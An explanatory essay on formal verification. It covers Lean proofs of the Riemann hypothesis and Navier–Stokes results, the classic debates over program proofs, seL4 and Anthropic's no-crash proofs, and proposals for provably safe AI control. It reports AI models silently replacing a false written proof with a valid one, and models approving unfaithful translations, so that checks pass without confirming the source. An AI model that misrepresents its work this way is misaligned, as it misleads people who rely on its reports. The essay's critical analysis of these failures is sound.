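A short Lean example, adapted from one of Schiller's, shows why a trivial step does no harm:

```
structure Bundle (n : Nat) where
  geometry : True
  total : n = 2 + 3

def b : Bundle 5 := ⟨True.intro, rfl⟩

theorem five : 5 = 2 + 3 := b.total
```

A Bundle for n contains two proofs, one of "True" and one of n = 2 + 3. The first is worthless, but the theorem uses only the second. Lean will reject any attempt to make a Bundle for 6 because 6 = 2 + 3 has no proof, and a proof of "True" does not help to prove it.

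A trivial definition in the statement makes the theorem worthless. The predicate Safe, for instance, was defined so that every action counted as safe, even "delete everything". A reader therefore has to look up every definition used in the statement, but can ignore those used only in the proof.

In the Riemann library, anyGeometry occurs only in the proof. The definitions of the Riemann hypothesis and the zeta function come from Mathlib, not the library. As a further check, Schiller wrote out the hypothesis in full, without using its name, and Lean accepted Alpöge's theorem as a proof of it.

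The theorem also has no hypotheses of its own. A theorem of the form "if A, then P" is worthless when A can never be true. If the final theorem had been "if this geometric object exists, then the Riemann hypothesis holds", critics could reasonably have asked whether the object exists. A condition that is always true causes no such problem, since "if True, then P" is equivalent to P.

Someone could also assume the conclusion by declaring it as an axiom. Lean reports that the theorem depends on only three axioms, all standard throughout Mathlib. One of them allows a proof to pick an element from any non-empty collection. None of the three involves zeta functions or primes.

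Schiller gave a logical reason why things like the degenerate object and the equalities that hold by definition need not weaken a proof, but did not trace them. To prove that 2xy ≤ x² + y², one can define H as (x² + y²)/2. Since (x − y)² is never negative, xy ≤ H. By definition, H ≤ (x² + y²)/2. Therefore xy ≤ (x² + y²)/2, and doubling both sides gives the result. H was chosen to make the second step trivial, but the first step still needs an argument, and the conclusion is true.

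Nielsen's manuscript also discusses a run in which comparator rejected the proof under a different version of Lean. Schiller did not investigate the rejection. The older checkers in Sutherland's tests did not accept the proof either, which suggests one possible cause, but nobody seems to have established what happened. The later comparisons succeeded.

Nielsen was right that some definitions in the library contain less geometry than their names suggest, so the library is a poor explanation of why the hypothesis is true. If its geometry is as weak as Nielsen says, the mathematics that proves the zeros lie on the line must be somewhere else among the 1.48 million constants, and Schiller did not find it. Schiller claims only to have answered Nielsen's argument. The evidence that the theorem is true comes from the statement check and the independent checkers.

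### A written proof and its Lean version

Alpöge's release had no written argument to compare with the Lean code, but OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof for its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* that OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. The result is that a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time, under a smooth outside force.

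Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not show that the paper's argument is correct. Autoformalization, the translation by AI of ordinary language into a formal language, can have two aims:

- **To prove a formal statement.** Someone has already translated the theorem faithfully into Lean. The AI uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising its Lean proof until Lean accepts it.
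- **To validate a written text.** The AI must translate every definition, lemma and argument without changing its meaning.

If the only aim is acceptance by Lean, the AI may repair or replace the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are non-negative. The factorization is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the expression equals 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean's check confirms the original claim even though the written proof is wrong.

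They report two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One concerns an operation that turns a function F into another function G. The paper bounds G and its first m derivatives in terms of F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5 derivatives of F, so it is too weak to establish the paper's version. The bounds differ because the two proofs sum different infinite series.

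The other mismatch is in an argument that two solutions must be identical. The paper bounds a quantity involving pressure in terms of B, which measures the difference between the two velocities in a region. The bound in the Lean version also includes A, which measures how sharply that difference changes from place to place. The paper's proof cites a published theorem about certain operators, whereas the Lean proof uses a simpler case that is easier to prove.

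Bastounis and colleagues checked these passages by hand and with GPT-6 Astra, and suspect there are more mismatches. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. The paper's four-derivative estimate may well be true even though OpenAI formalized only the five-derivative one. But anyone who uses the four-derivative estimate in other work cannot cite the Lean proof to support it.

### Why faithful translation is hard

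Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general result about translation. A textbook might number all polynomials of a certain kind, pick one, and define n as the smallest natural number for which an equation based on that polynomial has no solution in natural numbers. It might then set r = 1/(n + 1) and state that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if there is an n for which the equation has no solution. For some polynomials, the equation has a solution for every n, so the r that the textbook defines does not exist. Bastounis and colleagues say that a faithful translator must refuse to translate the remark in such cases. They prove that no program can always identify these cases, even with a hypothetical device that can determine whether any given program finishes. More elaborate versions of the example are even harder to decide.

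Lean's acceptance does not solve this problem. If the equation is x + y = n, then x = n, y = 0 is a solution for every n, so no suitable n exists. But Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the remark even though no number fits the textbook's definition.

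The theorem limits translators that must always answer correctly, either with a faithful translation or with a refusal. Like Rice's theorem, it does not prevent a program from handling most cases and answering "don't know" in the rest. In the example, a fairly natural solution is to write "if there is such an n, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", which is true whether or not n exists. This would presumably be unfaithful by Bastounis and colleagues' standard, because the textbook assumed that n exists. But it would not mislead anyone, and the translator could write it without solving an impossible problem.

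The default value is a more practical concern. Readers of a formal statement have to know what Lean does when a set is empty or a function has no ordinary value, as with ζ at 1, or they can accept a statement that doesn't mean what they think it does.

### How far the objection reaches

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the Navier–Stokes theorem to be correct, but they object to treating it as a check of the paper. That objection doesn't apply to the Riemann proof, which had no paper, as Torres points out. In both cases, belief in the theorem depends on people reading a formal statement and the definitions behind it. Pollack is still right that no machine can compare a formula with an informal idea, but people who know the subject can do so for one statement at a time.

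Comparing a formal statement with the claim is easiest when the definitions are already in a well-reviewed library. Buzzard's Xena post gives two harder examples. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right, since a random mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false.

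Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the one the paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" beside the paper's title could easily conclude that the main theorem has been checked.

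The problem grows when one project translates thousands of statements. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. One looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements and could not find any formalized statement without a fatal error. Another found that the theorems proved in the algebraic geometry section were exactly those already in Mathlib. These comments come from an online discussion, not a systematic audit, but they suggest that acceptance by Lean and approval by other models were poor evidence of faithful translation.

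Written proofs without formal checks can also contain errors. OpenAI's release included three papers without Lean code that have since been retracted because of a sign error. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had written to Vakil about problems they had found with the help of AI models.

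### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

A checked proof that nobody understands still settles whether the theorem is true. Many results in number theory have the form "if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then ...", and mathematicians can now drop the condition. They can also import the theorem into other Lean proofs without studying the 17 million lines.

A passed check is much less helpful to someone who wants to solve a different problem with the same ideas. Bastounis and colleagues argue that one of the main reasons people were interested in the Riemann hypothesis was that they hoped the techniques in a proof would be useful elsewhere. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids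 without friction, comes first because people can read it. A new Navier–Stokes proof by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster is second because it has a clear strategy but still needs a properly written paper. The Riemann proof is last because it existed only in Lean.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a related complaint in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers this basically an appeal to authority. Mathematicians develop their intuition by trying to refute a claim and seeing why they fail, and a certificate does not give them that experience. Most mathematicians already appeal to authority when they rely on published theorems whose proofs they have never read. The Riemann proof is unusual because, when it appeared, no group of specialists had understood the whole argument and could explain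 it to everyone else.

Formal proofs can help people reach that understanding. Slides from Lean (2026), the project that develops the proof assistant, describe an earlier case in which the mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about a difficult theorem of his own. A team led by Johan Commelin formalized the proof with only minor corrections and simplified it without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean an assistant in navigating the "thick jungle" of the argument. However, the team had Scholze's written proof to follow.

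The Riemann library gives readers less guidance. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that only one of its files contained comments. Volunteers who tried to remove unused code could cut at most about 8%, and their shortened version never compiled. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof and that the rest builds the tools this argument needs, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. Sernau's rewrite includes a longer, more readable edition of about 300,000 lines, with documentation.

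Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof for the zeta function with the help of several AI models. The version of 22 November has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory. It does not fully prove any of the thirteen.

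## Proofs about programs and the behaviour of physical machines

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about numbers, so a valid proof of the right formal statement settles it. People who verify a program usually want to know what a physical computer will do when it runs the program. Computer scientists and philosophers have disputed since the 1970s whether a proof can establish that.

### Proofs that nobody reads

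De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after others have read the proof, explained it to colleagues, simplified it and used it in their own work, not merely because somebody has derived it from axioms. This process tends to expose mistakes.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that proofs about programs would never go through this process. Such proofs are long and dull, full of small facts about array positions and loop counters, and nobody would want to present one at a blackboard. Real programs also have complicated specifications and change all the time, so a proof would soon be out of date. They concluded that program proofs "will not play the same key role" in computer science as proofs do in mathematics. They had gone further in an earlier version of the paper, writing that verification,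 as many computer scientists understood it, was "bound to fail in its primary purpose".

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" also objects to automatic verification. It describes a programmer who gives a 300-line program to a verifier and returns hours later to find 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would have to take this message on faith. The paper also argues that the message would never appear in practice, because any large program contains mistakes. The programmer would fix one, try again and get "NOT VERIFIED" every time.

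The journal printed several letters in reply under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, including one from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. In a later note on this *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport credits the paper with excellent observations but objects to the choice it offered between engineering that ignores verification and an unrealistic view held only by the most naive supporters of verification. Lamport concedes that there were quite a few such supporters.

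The practical part of the 1979 argument is weaker now. De Millo and colleagues could point out that Bertrand Russell had filled three volumes with formal proofs without getting beyond elementary arithmetic. But AI systems can now fail a check hundreds of times and revise the proof after each failure. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes engineers' new interest in verification mainly to AI coding agents, which write programs that their users don't fully understand and also make verification faster. As Pollack pointed out, a sceptic can also read a small checker instead of the proof.

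No checker can decide whether a theorem was worth proving, so that judgement still depends on a social process. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) discusses two older projects, the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4. People assumed that the developers had proved something substantial because the work was so hard and their reputations depended on it. Other researchers reviewed both projects and built on them, yet both still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and reviewers can't give all of it the attention that CompCert and seL4 received.

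### A proof about a model

In *The limits of correctness*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argues that a proof of correctness, even one that everyone has read, shows only that a program agrees with somebody's description of what it should do. A program deals with the world through a model, such as a list of water levels that stands for a river. Logic can relate the program to the model because both are formal, but no formal theory relates the model to the world.

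Smith opens with a false alarm from October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which the designers had not considered. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the error, because the specification did not account for the moon either.

Every model must leave out most of the world to be useful, and its designers have to choose what to omit before they know which omissions will matter. Smith therefore gives engineers a practical reason to look for missing conditions, although no list of conditions can be complete.

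### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, makes a more general claim. One target was the hope that Tony Hoare, who developed an influential method for proving programs correct, had expressed in 1969. Hoare looked forward to establishing the correctness of a program, its compiler and the computer's hardware with "mathematical certainty", so that only the reliability of the electronics would remain in doubt. Fetzer's argument against this kind of certainty has five premises:

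1. A deductive proof establishes only what follows from its assumptions.
2. An algorithm is a logical structure, so a proof can establish facts about it.
3. A program is a causal model of an algorithm: when it runs, it makes a physical machine do things.
4. What a physical machine does depends on its construction and the laws of nature, and people can learn about these only from experience.
5. To verify a program is to guarantee how it will perform when it runs.

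No proof can therefore verify a program in this sense. Fetzer writes that a generally applicable and completely reliable method of this kind is "not even a theoretical possibility". Fetzer thinks people overlook this because they use "program" in two senses, proving something about a logical structure and then applying the conclusion to a running machine.

For example, a proof establishes that the largest-number program returns 7 for the list [5, 3, 7]. Suppose a faulty memory chip flips one bit of the 7, changing it from 111 in binary to 011, which is 3. The program then returns 5. The proof contains no mistake, but its assumption that the list stays the same is false on this computer.

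### The reply from applied mathematics

Defenders of verification replied that a program proof is applied mathematics. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes if its steel has a certain strength. The calculation does not establish the steel's strength, so somebody tests samples. Few people would conclude from this that the mathematics of bridges is impossible or that engineers should stop using it.

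The same division applies to a program B. Let M be a formal model of the computer and P the property people want:

- T: every run of B on the model M has property P.
- H: whatever the physical computer does when it runs B matches some run of M.

T and H together imply that the physical computer's behaviour has property P. T is a theorem whose proof a machine can check. H is a claim about a physical object, and the evidence for it comes from manufacturing tests and experience. The proof of T therefore establishes that the computer's behaviour has P if H holds.

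The two sides disagree about less than the titles of their papers suggest:

| Premise | Fetzer | Defenders of verification |
|---|---|---|
| A proof establishes only what follows from its assumptions | accepts | accept |
| A proof can establish facts about an algorithm | accepts | accept |
| A program is something that acts on a physical machine | accepts | accept this for a running program, but add that its text is also a mathematical object |
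| People know physical machines only through experience | accepts | accept |
| To verify a program is to guarantee its performance | accepts, as the claim to refute | reject |

Fetzer's argument refutes the stronger promise that a proof alone guarantees what a computer will do, but it does not rule out proving T. Serious people came close to making that promise when they used the phrase "mathematical certainty". Keles makes a similar complaint about current usage and would replace "formally verified software" with a description of which properties have been proved, and of what.

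McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces the practice back to Alan Turing, in 1948, and John von Neumann, who each showed how to prove a small program correct using an early form of the loop-invariant method. The mathematics was about forty years old when Fetzer wrote, and his objection concerns what people may conclude from it.

### The assumptions behind seL4

The seL4 kernel shows what a conditional theorem looks like in a real system. It is a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs on the same computer apart. In 2009, its developers completed a proof that about 8,700 lines of C code behave only as an abstract specification allows. They also published what the proof assumed, including the following:

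| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The compiler translates the C code correctly | a faulty optimization removes a permission check |
| About 600 lines of assembly code are correct | the code forgets to save a register when it switches programs |
| The start-up code leaves the kernel in the right initial state | a table contains a wrong address from the beginning |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | the processor uses an old record of which memory a program may access |
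| The hardware works as its manual describes | a defective or overheated chip computes a wrong value |

The proof also assumes that devices such as network cards do not write directly to memory that the kernel relies on. A system's builder can switch off direct memory access, restrict it with special hardware, or trust the devices' software.

Engineers can examine each assumption, and researchers can sometimes replace one with a proof. A few years after the original result, they proved for some versions of seL4 that the machine code matched the C code. Users of those versions no longer had to trust the compiler, but they had to trust a formal description of the processor's instructions.

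Assumptions about hardware can fail. Appel's definition of a load instruction, for example, includes the condition m′ = m, meaning that reading memory does not change it. In 2014, researchers showed that on many ordinary memory chips, repeatedly reading the same rows at high speed can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. Every proof that relies on m′ = m remains valid, but H is false for those chips because the computer can do something that no run of the model does.

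### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published conditional theorems of this kind on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz-tests open-source software.

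OSS-Fuzz tests a library through entry points, small programs that pass a string of bytes to some of the library's functions. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, the researchers turned the expected outcome of each test into a property of a compiled program for RISC-V, a family of processors. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. For each of 239 entry points, the theorem has roughly this form:

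For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally on the modelled machine, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing them all is impossible. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proofs, including around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. De Millo and colleagues were right that such proofs would be too long for anyone to read, but they did not expect a machine to write and check them in weeks.

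OpenNET also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. These discoveries are useful whatever one thinks of the proofs, since anyone can confirm a bug by running an input that makes the program fail.

Proofs about compiled programs, like those in proof-carrying code, do not depend on the compiler. Keles adds that one model of the processor works for every programming language. If the compiled program includes its language's runtime, the proof has to cover the runtime too. This matters because runtimes can contain bugs, as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* showed for Lean.

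The model is simpler than most real systems. It formally describes Linux on RISC-V running a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory. The program is statically linked, so it contains its own copy of every library it uses. The proofs therefore do not cover interactions between threads, libraries loaded when the program starts, or faulty hardware.

The 239 theorems also include only the proofs that succeeded. Anthropic published specifications for some targets that it could not prove, and invited other people to check its work independently. Some programs needed changes before the proof would succeed, so anyone still using the old version of such a library is running code that the theorem does not cover.

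### The same library on another processor

Someone who uses one of these libraries on an ordinary x86 server is running a program that the theorems about the RISC-V program do not cover. The two programs come from the same source code, but they contain different instructions, and even correct compilers can give the same C code different meanings.

Here is a short example in C, where table has 256 entries:

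```
char c = next_byte();
n = table[c];
```

Under the C standard, whether a plain char can be negative depends on the system. On RISC-V Linux, it ranges from 0 to 255, so every byte is a valid position in the table. On x86 Linux, it usually ranges from −128 to 127. The byte 200 then becomes −56, and the program reads memory 56 entries before the start of the table. A proof could correctly establish that these two lines never read outside the table on RISC-V, even though they can on x86.

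The supporting software also differs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that the RISC-V programs use musl, a small version of the standard C library. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a larger version that the system usually loads separately. glibc selects between several versions of some functions depending on the processor. Leip reports that musl's RISC-V version of strcmp, a function that compares pieces of text, has 14 instructions and 4 branches, while the version glibc selected for Leip's x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Upgrading to a different x86 processor can therefore change which code runs, even if the program stays the same.

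The RISC-V proof is still good evidence for the owner of the x86 server, because many memory errors come from source code mistakes that would cause trouble on any processor. The attempted proofs exposed hundreds of bugs, and if the library's maintainers accept the fixes, users on every processor benefit. But the inference from RISC-V to x86 rests on the similarity of the two cases and is not itself proved, so the owner should keep testing the x86 version.

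Zellic, a security firm, and its partner V12 are trying to extend the proofs to x86. They have built a Lean model of 64-bit x86 programs under Linux, and Leip describes a proof about every run of one static program that uses glibc. Every run that reaches its main function ends in a specified way. A run may also crash during glibc's start-up, but the theorem still limits what the program may do in that case, such as what it may output.

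In this proof, Leip assumes, among other things, that the processor matches the one in the development machine, that the kernel does not refuse certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. The model also leaves out threads and separately loaded libraries. It is closer than the RISC-V model to what most people run, but so far it has a proof for one complete program of this kind rather than 239.

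### What "does not crash" leaves out

A program that never crashes can be useless, as can a packet filter that rejects every packet. For example, an image library that returned a blank picture for every file would exit normally on all inputs.

What a no-crash theorem establishes depends on what the original test checks. Suppose a test compresses the input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output equals the input. A failed assertion counts as a crash, so the theorem establishes that no data are lost for any input below the limit. If another test only decompresses the input and ignores the result, its theorem establishes far less, though each test would count as one proved entry point.

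The theorem also covers only the way the entry point uses the library. If the entry point is a test that reads a file with the default settings, the theorem does not cover an application that changes the settings or calls the same functions in a different order. As EconoTimes notes, it does not establish that the library has no other bugs.

The researchers also proved stronger properties in a few cases. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard, RFC 1950. For a user who needs correct data, this is much more useful than a proof that the code does not crash, provided the researchers translated the standard into logic correctly.

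### What testing and better models can change

Researchers can extend a model to include something it used to leave out. Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues (2026) built LAPSE, a framework for proofs about machine code in which the model allows hardware faults. A proof can then assume that any faults are of the kinds the model describes, instead of assuming that the processor never makes a mistake. If the model allows one stored bit to flip during a run and two flip on a real chip, the theorem does not apply to that run.

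People can also test the model against the real system. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a formal model can serve as a reference for fuzzing, in which engineers run the model and the software on the same inputs and investigate every difference. Anthropic's work includes such a test. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how CPython, the standard version, behaves. OpenNET reports that the researchers ran over 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the interpreter and CPython, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining 850 or so were known unusual cases. This comparison could have revealed a mistake in the formal account, which the proof could not do because it relied on that account.

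If a model and a machine disagree on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 1.7 million tests without a disagreement, one could be fairly confident that p is below two in a million. This bound applies only to inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs. It doesn't cover an attacker, who can choose inputs deliberately and needs only one that exploits a disagreement.

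More tests make this bound smaller, but no finite number brings it to zero. A more detailed model does not remove the need for tests either. Engineers could describe the processor's circuits and prove that these carry out its instructions correctly, but somebody would still have to establish that the actual chip matches the description. No advance in proof technology can change this part of Fetzer's and Smith's arguments, because a proof can only be about a description of the machine.

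A chip that departs from its manual is probably a small part of the risk for the owner of the x86 server. Threads, separately loaded libraries and processor-dependent code are much more likely to cause trouble, and researchers can add all of these to their models. Choosing a stronger property than "does not crash" could matter even more. The owner needs a better specification for that, because even with a perfect model of the machine, a proof that the program does not crash would not rule out every picture being blank.

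## Proposals to require proofs of safety from AI systems

Some researchers want to apply proof-carrying code to what AI systems do in the world. In Necula and Lee's work, the code producer had to prove that a packet filter would not access forbidden memory. Under the newer proposals, a producer might have to prove that an AI system will not help anybody make a biological weapon. The specification would have to describe harm to people, and the model used in the proof would have to include much more than a processor.

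### Hardware that runs only proven programs

No AI, however capable, can find a valid proof of a false statement in a sound logic. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using this fact to control AI systems that people don't trust.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that computers run a program only if it has a valid proof that it meets a specification people have approved. Dangerous equipment, such as drones and machines that make DNA, would contain secure hardware that checks each action against formal rules before allowing it, which they call a provable contract. They would apply these measures first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to the chips that run AI and the factories that make those chips.

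One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design and spread a virus. The design software would need a proof that the virus was safe for people before producing it. The data centre would run only certified programs, and the DNA machine and the drones meant to spread the virus would each need their own proof of safety. The attackers would have to defeat all of these checks.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect neural networks themselves to carry proofs, because their inner workings are too messy. Instead, a network would learn a task, and software would turn what the network had learned into ordinary code. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about the proposal, Tegmark (2023) explains that "provable" means the laws of physics make the harm impossible. He also describes a small demonstration in which a network learned to add numbers, a program extracted the method as Python code, and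 Dafny proved that the code works for all numbers, including those absent from the training data.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. But a proof rules out only the harms that the specification describes. They recognise that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to specify, and suggest starting with simpler requirements, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer system. A system that met this requirement would still let a thief log in with a stolen password.

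### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A larger group, which included Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed a broader approach called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
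- The verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

This evidence can be a proved upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, rather than a proof that harm is impossible. It can also be an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computing. Society could then decide how often it will tolerate accidents of a given size.

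Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone are not enough. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car that completes a million miles without trouble probably has a low failure rate, but that rate would no longer apply if other drivers later became more aggressive around such cars. A proof would also depend on an assumption about other drivers, but somebody would have to write that assumption into the world model, where others could question it.

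The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, it should also be conservative, meaning it allows for everything that could happen and probably some things that could not.

### A certificate for a fridge

Suppose a pharmacy's fridge must stay within 1 degree of its target temperature. Write x for the difference from the target in degrees, and x′ for the rate at which x changes, in degrees per hour. A simple model is:

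x′ = −x + d

The term −x represents a control system that pulls the temperature back harder the further it strays. The disturbance d represents everything else that affects the temperature, such as warm air coming in through the door. The assumptions are that |x| ≤ 0.5 at the start and |d| ≤ 0.5 at all times.

A certificate that x never reaches 1 or −1 is the function B(x) = x² − 0.25. Engineers call it a barrier function, and it has to pass three checks:

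1. B is at most 0 at every permitted starting temperature. This holds because x² ≤ 0.25 whenever |x| ≤ 0.5.
2. B is positive at every unsafe temperature. If |x| ≥ 1, then B is at least 0.75.
3. B never increases while it is 0 or more. Its rate of change is 2x · x′ = −2x² + 2xd. Since |d| ≤ 0.5, this is at most |x| · (1 − 2|x|), which is never positive when |x| ≥ 0.5.

The fridge could reach an unsafe temperature only if B rose from 0 to 0.75, which the third check rules out. The temperature always stays within 0.5 degrees of the target. The proof covers every pattern of disturbances within the limit without simulating any of them.

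Now suppose somebody leaves the door ajar, so that d is constantly 1.2. If x starts at 0.5, then after t hours:

x = 1.2 − 0.7e⁻ᵗ

This reaches 1 when eᵗ = 3.5, after about 1.25 hours. The proof contains no error, but one of its assumptions is false, as in Fetzer's argument about programs and physical machines.

A more conservative model might allow disturbances up to 0.9. The function x² − 0.81 then passes the same checks, and the temperature stays within 0.9 degrees. If the model allows disturbances up to 1.2, no valid certificate exists because the fridge can become too warm, so the engineer has to improve the fridge. Doubling the strength of the control system changes the model to x′ = −2x + d, and the temperature then stays within 0.6 degrees even with the door ajar.

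For a complicated system, finding a suitable function can be very hard. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann suggests training neural networks to serve as such functions. A small trusted program would still have to check the trained networks.

### Harm, people and biology

The fridge has one number to control and an agreed limit for it. Critics argue that nobody has an adequate specification or model for the harms that most worry the proposals' supporters.

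A specification against misinformation, for example, cannot simply forbid false statements, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody presents it as a picture of a different event. Whether the photograph does harm depends on who sees it and what they already believe. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalise in general. They suggest defining the terms for particular settings, and checking a system against several specifications to allow for uncertainty about which is right.

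Narrower definitions of harm make the proof easier but leave out more harms. A specification for a chatbot could forbid it from publishing a photograph without its original date and location. A program could check this rule, and the rule would prevent some deception, but complying with it would not establish that the chatbot's messages are harmless.

Biology also lacks detailed enough models. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell, with about two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a new virus might affect it for years. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects to Tegmark and Omohundro's idea of proving that DNA is safe for people before a machine makes it. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

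Omohundro has since defended a simpler rule, under which the machine makes only DNA sequences that carry a digital signature from an approved authority. This needs no model of the human body. A proof could establish that the machine never makes an unsigned sequence, as long as its hardware behaves as described and nobody can tamper with it. A committee would still have to judge which sequences are dangerous, and it might be wrong. The rule could also delay useful research, since the machine would not make a new vaccine until the committee had approved it.

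This reply is convincing about the machine, but it gives up the original claim that a proof would show the DNA to be safe. The proof would instead establish that nobody can use that machine to bypass the committee.

### What nobody can measure

Even a perfect model needs a description of the initial state, which may be harder to get than the model itself. In 2024, scientists at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 million gigabytes, and people had corrected only a small fraction of its cells by hand.

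But a proof can cover a range of starting conditions. The fridge's certificate holds for every starting temperature within 0.5 degrees of the target, so a cheap thermometer is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to handle uncertainty about starting conditions in this cautious way, and to use data to reduce it.

Ranges can become too wide to be useful. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) proposes a list of projects for advancing these methods, and a discussion below the list gives a simple example. If x lies between 0 and 1, a program that works out the range of each x separately will conclude only that x − x lies between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. The eBPF verifier made the same kind of mistake with the two stack traces, and a certificate fixed it by supplying the missing relation. A large neural network has many more relations to track, and one participant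 in the discussion expects the ranges for such networks to become so wide that they exclude nothing.

When people are involved, better calculation may not remove the uncertainty. If a drug is harmless to most patients but fatal to a few with an unknown condition, no calculation can prove that it is safe for an untested patient. A conservative model would rule out the drug, which would also keep it from patients it could help.

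### Limits on probability

If a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most p when all its assumptions hold, and the probability that at least one assumption fails is at most q, then the total probability of harm is at most p + q.

For the fridge, p is 0. If staff leave the door ajar on one night in a hundred, then q is at least 1% a night, and making the medicine safer requires a better door or an alarm, not a better proof. The proof helps identify which events to count, but the evidence for q comes from records and tests. A guarantee about the real world therefore still relies partly on the methods that Dalrymple and colleagues consider insufficient by themselves.

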